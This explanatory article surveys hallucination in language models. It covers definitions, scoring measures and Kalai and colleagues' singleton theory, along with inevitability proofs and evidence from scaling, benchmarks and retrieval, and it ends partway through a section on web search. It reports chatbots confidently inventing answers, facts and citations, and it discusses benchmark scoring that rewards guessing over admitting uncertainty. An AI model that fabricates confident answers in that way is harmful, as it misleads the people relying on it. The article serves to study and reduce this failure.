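# Hallucination in language models: whether larger models can fix it, or whether "I don't know" must be rewarded

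## What hallucination is, and two ways to reduce it

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Hallucinations usually read just like true statements, so they are hard to catch unless the reader already knows the answer.

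In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know or asked where the letters came from. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a similar case. Staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and then for his birthday, and it gave three different titles and three different dates, all of them wrong.

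Errors like these can become rarer in two ways. The model can "know" more, in the loose sense usual in this field that it gives the right answer when asked, or it can stop answering when it doesn't know. A model that had learned Kalai's birthday would give the date, and one that hadn't could still reply "I don't know", which is not a hallucination. Much of the argument about hallucination is over which of these changes matters more, and whether building larger models produces both or only the increase in knowledge.

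### Invented facts and contradicted documents

Researchers use "hallucination" for two different failures. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts a text that the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the news article being summarized said the agency approved it in 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the supplied text neither supports nor refutes. The paper's example is the claim that in 1885 hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger", an animal that never existed.

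The dispute over scale and incentives is mainly about invented facts. When a summary contradicts its source, the model had the right information but used it wrongly, and a reader can check the summary against the source. An invented fact is harder to check, and it raises the question of what a model should do when it lacks the information to answer.

These two terms come from a time when most text-generating programs did one narrow job, such as translation or summarisation, and their output was always meant to be faithful to a source text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that the definition shifted once people began asking general-purpose models open questions, and that the choice of definition now determines what a test measures. Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed a different pair of terms in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large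 Language Models*. Factuality hallucinations conflict with the real world or make things up about it, while faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or the supplied text.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that this confuses hallucination with factual error. They compare a model's output only with its training data and the user's input. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and answers that Tokyo hosted them. The answer is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. If a user instead supplies a document placing the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination on their definition because it contradicts the document, even though it is true of the world.

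There is a good case for the distinction because the remedies differ. Fresher data would correct the Tokyo answer, while abstaining would only avoid it. But outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model's training data, and the tests at the centre of the dispute compare answers with established facts instead. The Tokyo answer is a hallucination by that standard, and the Paris answer is not. Both standards count it as a hallucination when a model, in another of Bang and colleagues' examples, describes Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

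### Training, testing and abstaining

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, which takes the most computing power. In this stage, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false. The resulting base model writes fluently and has learned many facts, but for statistical reasons it also has gaps in its knowledge.

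Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on examples of good responses, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and an algorithm adjusts it to make the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences between responses or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. At this stage, developers can choose whether "I don't know" earns a reward.

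A model's scale is its number of parameters together with the data and computing power used to train it. For years most improvement came from increasing scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A more capable model is therefore not always a larger one, and evidence about size does not necessarily apply to capability in general.

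Developers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. One that matters for hallucination is *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its first version had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no web search or documents, and are told to answer only if confident. A separate model then grades each response. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that expresses uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted.

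That last response is an abstention, a response that declines to give an answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists three kinds of reason to abstain: the question may have no answer, the model may be too unsure of its answer, or answering may conflict with human values, as when a request is dangerous. Only the first two bear on hallucination, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may well know the answer. The paper also treats abstention as a matter of degree, so a model that says it cannot answer and then guesses anyway has partially abstained. Benchmarks mostly reduce this range to a few categories. Kalai and colleagues use three (correct, incorrect, abstain) and describe the scheme as deliberately simple.

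### Counting the errors

Four measures recur in the literature, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another.

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The wrong-answer share is the share of all questions that it answers incorrectly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions.
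- The net score is accuracy minus the wrong-answer share, so that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention counts zero.

A simple identity connects the first three. Let a test have N questions, of which the model answers c correctly and w wrongly. The remaining responses are abstentions or, on benchmarks that recognise them, partially correct answers. The number of responses that were not correct is then N − c, and

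w/N = (N − c)/N × w/(N − c).

The left side is the wrong-answer share. On the right, (N − c)/N is 1 minus accuracy and w/(N − c) is the hallucination rate. In words:

wrong-answer share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

The first factor measures how often the model fails to produce the right answer. The second measures how often, having failed, it states something false instead of holding back. (If accuracy is 100%, no failures remain, the hallucination rate has no value and the wrong-answer share is zero.)

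Take two invented models and a test of 100 questions. Guesser knows more and answers everything. Abstainer knows less and mostly declines.

| | Guesser | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 25 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 3 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 72 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 25% |
| Wrong-answer share | 40% | 3% |
| Hallucination rate | 40/40 = 100% | 3/75 = 4% |
| Net score | 20 | 22 |

By the identity, the share of wrong answers is 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.40 for Guesser and 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03 for Abstainer. Guesser has more than twice Abstainer's accuracy and over thirteen times as many wrong answers. It ranks far ahead on accuracy, but the two have almost the same net score.

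Guesser's developers can halve its errors in two ways. If they raise its accuracy to 80% and it still answers everything, the share of wrong answers falls to 0.20 × 1.00, or 20%. If they leave its accuracy at 60% but get it to abstain on half of the questions it would have got wrong, the share is 0.40 × 0.50, also 20%. The more knowledgeable version has a higher net score, 60 compared with 40, because added knowledge turns wrong answers into right ones, whereas abstention only removes them.

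The example assumes that Guesser can identify its own errors and withhold only those. A real model may also withhold answers that would have been right, and some of its right answers may have been lucky guesses. On a 100-question test with four options per question, a model that had learned 47 answers and guessed blindly at the other 53 would get about 13 of those right, for an accuracy of about 60%. If it stopped guessing, its accuracy would drop to 47%, though its knowledge would be unchanged. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of knowledge because it counts lucky guesses.

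The two factors don't have to improve together. Suppose a larger version of Abstainer doubles its accuracy to 50% but also becomes more likely to answer, and its hallucination rate rises from 4% to 20%. Its wrong-answer share is now 0.50 × 0.20, or 10%, more than three times what it was. We can only find out whether real models behave like this as they grow by measuring them.

### What a 4% hallucination rate means

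Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's current version, lists 4% as the lowest hallucination rate of any model as of December 2026, shared by two of Google's Gemini 4 models. This rate differs from both the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly and the share of the answers it gives that are wrong. Abstainer also has a rate of 4%, but it answered 3% of all the questions wrongly, and 3 of the 28 answers it gave were wrong, or about 11%.

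A model with the same 4% rate and an accuracy of 75% would give one wrong answer in 100 questions, and only about 1.3% of the answers it gave would be wrong. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model fails to get right, so readers also need its accuracy to judge how far to trust an answer.

Definitions of "hallucination rate" also vary. Kalai and colleagues use the term for the share of all responses that are wrong, as does OpenAI in its own account. By that definition, Guesser's rate is 40% and Abstainer's is 3%. By Artificial Analysis' definition, the rates are 100% and 4%. Neither definition is a mistake, but figures based on one can't be compared with figures based on the other, and only Artificial Analysis' definition separates a lack of knowledge from a habit of guessing.

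A model that abstained from every question would be useless, but its net score would be zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested, because nearly all of them gave more wrong answers than right ones. The best score on the current version of the test is 67, on a scale from −100 to 100, so a model that always abstained would now score far below the best.

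### Three positions

One position is that hallucination will disappear as models become more capable, because they will get more questions right and a model that is always right never hallucinates. Some add that only larger models are intelligent enough to recognise what they do not know. OpenAI describes both claims in order to reject them.

Kalai and colleagues defend a second position, that incentives must change. Models guess because the main benchmarks give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, and developers select and tune models by their scores on those benchmarks. On this view, greater knowledge helps but will never cover every question, so the scoring must make admitting uncertainty worthwhile.

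The third position is that the architecture makes hallucination permanent. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) calls it an innate limitation of large language models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) restates the thesis that no model with a finite number of parameters can correctly approximate every computable function, and that its output will therefore always be wrong on some inputs. If so, better training might make hallucinations rarer but could not eliminate them.

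## Why pretraining leaves a model with facts it cannot know

Some hallucinations are copies of mistakes in the training data. Kalai and colleagues have a theory about the others. They assume that every statement in the training text is true, and show that pretraining would still produce a model that makes false statements. *Nature* published the theory in April 2026, in the same article as their analysis of how benchmarks reward guessing. The article revises a preprint from September 2025.

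The theory depends on the difference between facts that follow a rule and facts that don't, which researchers call arbitrary. A model that has seen enough sums can learn to add, and then do sums it has never seen. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name or job, so a model that never came across the date can only guess one of 365 days, and will nearly always be wrong.

### Recognising true statements and producing them

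Judging whether a given statement is true looks like a different task from producing true statements. Kalai and colleagues prove a link between them: if a model fits its training text well but can't tell true statements from false ones, it must produce false ones. Their proof covers all the plausible statements of some kind, such as every statement that gives a person's birthday, and uses these symbols:

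- V is the set of true ("valid") statements and E is the set of false ones ("errors"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- p(x) is the probability of statement x in the training text. That text contains no errors, so p is zero for every false statement.
- p̂(x) is the probability that the base model produces x.
- err is the total probability that the model gives to false statements. When the statements are answers to questions, err is the wrong-answer share.

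In a hypothetical test called "Is it valid?", the task is to label a statement valid or invalid. An examiner tosses a fair coin to choose the statement. On heads, the examiner draws it from the training distribution, which contains only true statements. On tails, the examiner picks a false statement uniformly at random.

The base model's probabilities can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, although nobody trained it to do so. A statement x is labelled valid if the model gives it a probability p̂(x) greater than 1/|E|, where E is the set of false statements, and invalid otherwise. The threshold 1/|E| is the probability each false statement would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over them. The share of wrong labels is called err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Labelling at random would give an err_iiv of one half.

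Theorem 1 connects the two error rates:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. For birthdays it is 1/364. The term δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of statements that the classifier labels valid. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements from A and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The inequality has a short proof. Because each side of the coin has probability one half, 2·err_iiv is the share of training statements labelled invalid plus the share of false statements labelled valid:

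2·err_iiv = (1 − p(A)) + |A ∩ E|/|E|.

By the definition of δ, 1 − p(A) is at most δ plus 1 − p̂(A), the probability that the model gives to everything outside A. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest belongs to false statements outside A. Every false statement inside A has probability above 1/|E|, so |A ∩ E|/|E| is at most the total probability that the model gives to those statements. Adding the two bounds gives 2·err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is Theorem 1 rearranged.

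If a model never saw a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365, every date falls just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels all 365 statements invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, which comes up half the time, so err_iiv is 1/2. The set A is empty and δ is zero. Theorem 1 then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

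### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can run the "Is it valid?" test on every fact a model might state, but for arbitrary facts, a simple count of the training data can replace it. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the "missing mass", the probability that the next item drawn from a source has not appeared before.

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she saw only once. We can estimate the chance that her next bird will be a new species as 50/1,000, or 5%. The reasoning is that we can treat a bird picked at random from her record as if it were the next one she sees. Its species would be new if none of the other 999 birds belonged to it, which is true of the 50 birds whose species she saw only once.

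Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions and answers. A singleton is a question that the training data answers exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Imagine ten examples that give birthdays: five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two obscure people get one each. The singleton rate is 20%, because two singletons are divided by ten examples rather than by four people. It follows that about 20% of further examples from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the data.

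Theorem 3 turns this into a bound on errors. Each question c has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the other questions, and a set E_c of wrong ones. The training text gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", and both count as valid. Then, whatever the learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses.

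A learning algorithm's output cannot depend on answers missing from its training data, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. Whatever labels the model's probabilities produce for these questions, half will then be wrong on average. The doubling in Theorem 1 turns that half into the full missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

OpenAI's preprint gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This figure leaves out the bound's correction terms, whose total depends on the amount of data. With a billion examples, the 2/364 term and the sampling term each subtract about half a percentage point, which lowers the minimum to about 19% minus δ. With a million examples, the sampling term alone subtracts almost 12 points, and the minimum falls to about 8%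 minus δ.

The theorem also guarantees that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, which for a billion birthday examples is again about 20%. This model memorises every answer in the data and guesses evenly among the possible answers to the other questions. In this idealised setting, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can have.

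The calibrated model also says "I don't know" to some questions it can't answer, but only as often as such replies appear in the training text. A person who writes "I don't know when he was born" is describing a gap in their own knowledge, so a model that imitates such sentences at their natural frequency will produce them at a rate that doesn't depend on what the model itself has learned.

Unlike most birthdays, nearly every country's capital appears many times in ordinary text. The singleton rate is therefore close to zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. A model might still get a capital wrong, but for some other reason.

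Kalai and Vempala (2023) introduced the idea of counting singletons in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their earlier, simpler theory covers a model that produces statements without a prompt and never abstains. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. They called a fact that appears once a "monofact", and proved that the share of false statements is at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration and some small terms. The theorem requires that no unseen fact be much more likely than the others. If Alexa ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn the habit and the bound would weaken.

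Training on more text does not necessarily remove the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many datasets, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the dataset grows, because new text keeps adding new obscure facts. Developers also delete duplicate documents before training.

But the theory does not explain invented references. Chatbots have made up academic articles, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained made-up cases. Real articles are seldom singletons, because they appear on CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent references, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides article titles.

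### Why a good fit produces errors

All of these bounds subtract δ, so they matter only if δ is small. δ measures a weak form of calibration, which is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. She would also be calibrated if she announced the yearly average every morning, so calibration does not require much knowledge. The form δ measures is weak because it covers the agreement at only one threshold.

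Pretraining should make δ small because it minimises the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over text from the training distribution, and it is high when the model gives a low probability to text that does occur. Suppose a model produces statements from the set A 80% of the time, but they make up only 70% of the text. Then δ is 0.1, and the model can lower its loss by scaling down the probabilities of everything in A and scaling up the rest. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) show in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, that a very small rescaling changes the loss at a rate of p̂(A) − p(A), whose size is δ. As long as δ is above zero, some rescaling lowers the loss.

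This argument describes a typical outcome of training, and it can fail. It holds only if the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment and the loss is averaged over all text of that kind, including text outside the training set. A model that merely memorised its data would do badly on that average.

OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which both papers reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam and became less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on options A to D is different from calibration over freely produced statements, so the plots support the theory only indirectly.

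When δ is small, meaning the model is well calibrated, it will make errors about facts missing from its training data. For example, if 20% of birthday statements in the text from which the training data was drawn are about people missing from that data, a calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability for birthday statements on statements about such people. It cannot tell which dates are right, so almost all of that probability goes to wrong ones.

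A model can avoid the errors by giving up calibration. One that always replies "I don't know" never makes a false statement, but it gives that reply far more often than the training text does, so its δ is close to 1. A model that only repeats random training examples also makes no errors, but it never mentions the unseen facts that make up 20% of the wider text, so its δ is about 0.2. In both cases δ is large enough to reduce the lower bound to zero.

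### Errors that a better model would not make

Besides arbitrary facts, err_iiv can also be high because the model fails to capture a pattern in the data. In the preprint's tests, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with answers as high as 7.

The word DEEPSEEK contains one D, which a model can work out without having read the answer anywhere. Counting letters is difficult for language models because they process text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, and don't see the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. OpenAI takes this as a sign that DeepSeek-V3 was a poor model for the task.

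A trigram model, an older kind that predicts each word from the two words before it, shows the same thing with exact numbers. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give each ending the same probability after either prompt. If the prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. A model that can look further back avoids this error.

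A better architecture or more reasoning can remove errors in counting and grammar, but even a much more intelligent model cannot deduce a stranger's birthday from text that doesn't contain it.

### A test on small models

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026) reports the first experiments on the link between singletons, calibration and false statements. Miao and Kearns built their own training sets to control how often each fact appeared.

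The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were lists of six items from the film database IMDb: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model learned from 10,000 facts, drawn with repetition allowed, and produced 10,000 of its own. As the monofact rate, the share of training facts that appeared only once, rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The slope of one half is compatible with the theory because the models also became less calibrated as monofacts increased, and miscalibration lowers the minimum rate of false statements that the theory predicts.

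The theory also implies that deliberately miscalibrating a model could reduce its errors. Miao and Kearns tested this by giving extra weight to a small part of the training data, which makes a model overconfident about those facts and more likely to repeat them. In bigram models, adding weight to 312 of 5,000 examples halved the share of false statements in some cases.

They then fine-tuned four small neural networks (two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2) on up to 10,000 invented biographies with details such as birth date, home town and employer. Using data with a monofact rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training the smaller T5 model. This reduced the share of false statements by roughly 40% and left accuracy on direct questions about the same. For the GPT-2 models, late repetition made things worse, and early repetition reduced false statements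 by only 8–10%. Today's chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how the method would affect them.

These results support the direction of the theory but not its exact numbers. Miao and Kearns say that the coefficients varied a lot between models and data sets, and that they used the bound as a guide instead of checking it strictly. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the team changed the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data. The listed reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, whose theory was being tested. A model that favours familiar facts when it writes freely has not learned to abstain when someone asks about an unfamiliar one.

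### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* contains the best-known proof that every language model must hallucinate. The proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

We can list every model in some class, at every stage of its training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and every possible question as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If we define the "truth" so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on, then every model is wrong about at least one question. If we instead make the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The argument doesn't depend on how the models work, so it also holds for larger networks and more data.

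The conclusion depends on definitions under which each question has exactly one correct output and any other output is a hallucination. By that standard, a model hallucinates when it says "I don't know", even though it has stated nothing false. The paper concedes that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. But it argues that once a model answers a question from outside its training data, the answer is wrong in some "formal world".

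The general theorem in *Hallucination is Inevitable* is true but weak. Its proof starts with a fixed set of models and constructs a ground truth that contradicts them. By that standard, a pocket calculator that gives 11 for 3 + 8 is also wrong in a formal world where the answer is defined differently. OpenAI disputes the claim of inevitability with a similar example, a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood about the questions it covers, but it would be of little use for any others. *Hallucination is Inevitable* also acknowledges that its general theorem does not apply to models that draw on outside knowledge such as a database.

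Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object on different grounds. They accept that a model may be wrong about infinitely many questions, but point out that those questions can be extremely rare. Suppose that people ask one question half the time, another a quarter of the time, another an eighth, and so on forever. There are infinitely many questions from the eleventh onwards, but together they make up less than one in a thousand of those asked.

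With enough correct training data, the probability of an error can provably be made as small as anyone likes. But the proof uses a program that memorises question-and-answer pairs, and the data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions, so no developer could collect enough. The result refutes the claim that logic alone makes hallucination a practical problem, but it doesn't show that real models can stop hallucinating. The singleton bound is more informative here because it gives an error rate for a finite amount of data.

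Later work gives abstention a larger role. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a theorem by Bastounis that even an idealised system that reasons consistently must hallucinate infinitely often unless it can say "I don't know". *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can trivially prevent hallucination by abstaining on every input. On this account, the trade-off is between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing answers to a large range of questions. Computability theory limits the size of that range, but it doesn't force a system to make up answers to questions outside it.

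### Why the bounds do not bind finished chatbots

The bounds in Theorems 1 and 3 apply to pretrained base models, not to post-trained models, which include nearly all the chatbots people use. OpenAI's preprint states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and Kalai and Vempala warn against taking their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title.

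This is mathematically possible because δ can change after pretraining. Pretraining keeps δ small because it optimizes the model to match the training text. Post-training has different objectives, and a developer can use it to teach a model to say "I don't know" far more often than ordinary text does. That raises δ and lowers the minimum error rate, possibly to zero.

However, a larger δ does not guarantee fewer errors. A model that becomes overconfident in its guesses is also badly calibrated, and it may make at least as many false statements as before.

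## How far larger models and web search close the gaps in knowledge

The singleton bound concerns facts that appear in the training data once or never. Many other facts appear ten or a hundred times, so a model could learn them, but small models often don't. Larger models get more of these facts right, and web search can supply facts that were never in the training data. These gains are the best argument for expecting hallucination to fade as models become more capable.

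### How a model stores facts

A language model stores what it has learned across its parameters rather than in a list of facts, and each parameter plays a part in many facts and skills. When the training text includes the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make "Florence" more likely after similar words. The model recalls a fact more reliably if it appears thousands of times, because each appearance leads to another adjustment. A single adjustment is usually too small to make the model reliable, and later adjustments for other sentences can partly undo it.

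Which facts a model learns depends on its size as well as on repetition. A model has a finite number of parameters, each with finite precision, so it can hold only a finite amount of information, and arbitrary facts do not compress. Storing one of 365 possible birthdays takes about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365), and knowing other people's birthdays doesn't reduce that. Pretraining lowers the average loss over all the text, so a fact that appears 10,000 times counts for 10,000 times as much as one that appears once. If the model is too small to hold everything, training favours the common facts. A developer who wants it to learn rare facts as well can make it larger or train it on those facts more often.

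### What the early studies found

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much a model's accuracy depends on repetition in its training data. They searched several large training datasets with software that recognises the names of people, places and things. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then asked models trained on those datasets thousands of trivia questions. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the data held around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held around 10,000.

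The count of relevant documents is a rough measure. When the team read a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

Two checks count against the explanation that questions about obscure things are simply harder. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions, which removed about 30% of the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong.

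Kandpal and colleagues also found that, on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the accuracy of the BLOOM models by about the same number of percentage points. If this trend continued, a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong specialised system. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵, which is still more than 5,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B. A model of that size would take up 2,000 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

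Collecting more text of the same kind looked no more promising. Making a dataset five times larger usually brought only small gains, and datasets that different groups had gathered independently covered much the same facts.

Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were more pessimistic about size. They turned entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, into questions and sorted them by the popularity of their subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 16% and a version of the far larger GPT-3 scored 19%. They concluded that scale mainly helps models memorise popular facts and does little for obscure ones.

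Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, call scale highly beneficial for rare facts. The two groups disagree less than their wording suggests. Each tenfold increase in size adds a few points, which can look like steady progress or almost none, depending on how many such increases a developer can afford. GPT-4 showed the same decline from popular to obscure subjects in *Head-to-Tail* (2023), and even on extremely popular subjects it answered only 46% of questions correctly.

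These studies had to estimate how often each fact appeared in text that other people had collected. Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind controlled the training data completely in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024). They trained increasingly large models on data built from a knowledge graph, which is a database of statements that link two things by a relation, such as a film and its director. They counted an error only if the correct answer appeared word for word in that data.

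A model had to be about ten times larger than the size usually considered best for a given amount of computing power before its error rate on the training data fell to 5% or less. A model built to the usual guidance will therefore fail to learn many of the facts in its training data.

### What newer models know

Models have since improved much faster than those early trends suggested. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, they reported a top accuracy of 39%, reached by both GPT-5 and Grok 4. The top accuracy on the current version is 79%, reached by Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from this version, which lowered most models' scores, so the increase probably understates the progress.

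The published scores also show where the improvement came from. At launch, the best net score belonged to Claude 4.1 Opus, with an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8. The difference between the two figures is its wrong-answer share, about 31%. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so its wrong-answer share is about 12%. The identity from the first section splits each share into its two factors:

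| | 1 − accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 0.64 | about 0.49 | about 0.31 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 0.21 | about 0.57 | about 0.12 |

The newer model gives far fewer wrong answers because it has learned more facts. When it fails to produce the right answer, it is no more likely than its predecessor to decline to answer. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ and the published figures are rounded, but it supports the view that greater capability reduces hallucination.

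Google's models show a similar gain in knowledge. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) includes a recall test of trivia questions such as "Who played harmonica on 'The Rockford Files' theme song?" Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors on it than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wikipedia contains the answers to all the questions, and developers routinely train on it, so most of the errors that disappeared probably concerned facts already in the older model's training data. On another recall test, SimpleQA Verified, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 72.1%.

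It is harder to say how much of this is due to size, because companies seldom publish the parameter counts of their leading models, and better data and post-training also raise accuracy. The extrapolation to 10¹⁸ parameters assumed that developers would keep training models the way they had trained BLOOM, but their methods changed. It still fairly describes what size alone did for one family of models.

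### References that do not exist

Invented references were one of the best-known failures of early chatbots. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models and report that some, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invent a citation, though others still do. Turner (2026), in a commentary also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, takes their results to mean that the most advanced models invent citations at a rate at or near zero.

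This was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that Queen and Zou, at Stanford, retested on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding and called it expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. 44% had expired, including the one about citations, and another 34% had weakened. The weakened effects included invented software packages and hallucinations in niche subjects.

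The result fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models may invent references because their capacity is limited. If they were right, better models should stop inventing references, and the newest ones mostly have.

But invented references are still spreading through the scientific literature. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 2025 alone produced 146,932 hallucinated citations. The two findings are compatible because researchers writing in 2025 used models from that year or earlier, and even a low rate of invention produces many false references when enough people use the tools. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of the hallucinated citations.

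Accuracy also depends on the type of request. A model writing a short literature review can limit itself to works it recalls well. It has less choice when it must support every detailed claim with a source, and the models of late 2025 did much worse at that.

### What web search adds

Search makes a model more capable without making it larger. The model sends a query to a search engine and receives the results as part of its input, so it can copy a fact that its parameters don't contain. Kandpal and colleagues tested a simple version of this by giving older models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. Accuracy rose most for the rarest facts. A basic keyword search that added three paragraphs to each question also raised accuracy at every level of rarity, although it was somewhat worse at finding the right text for rare facts.

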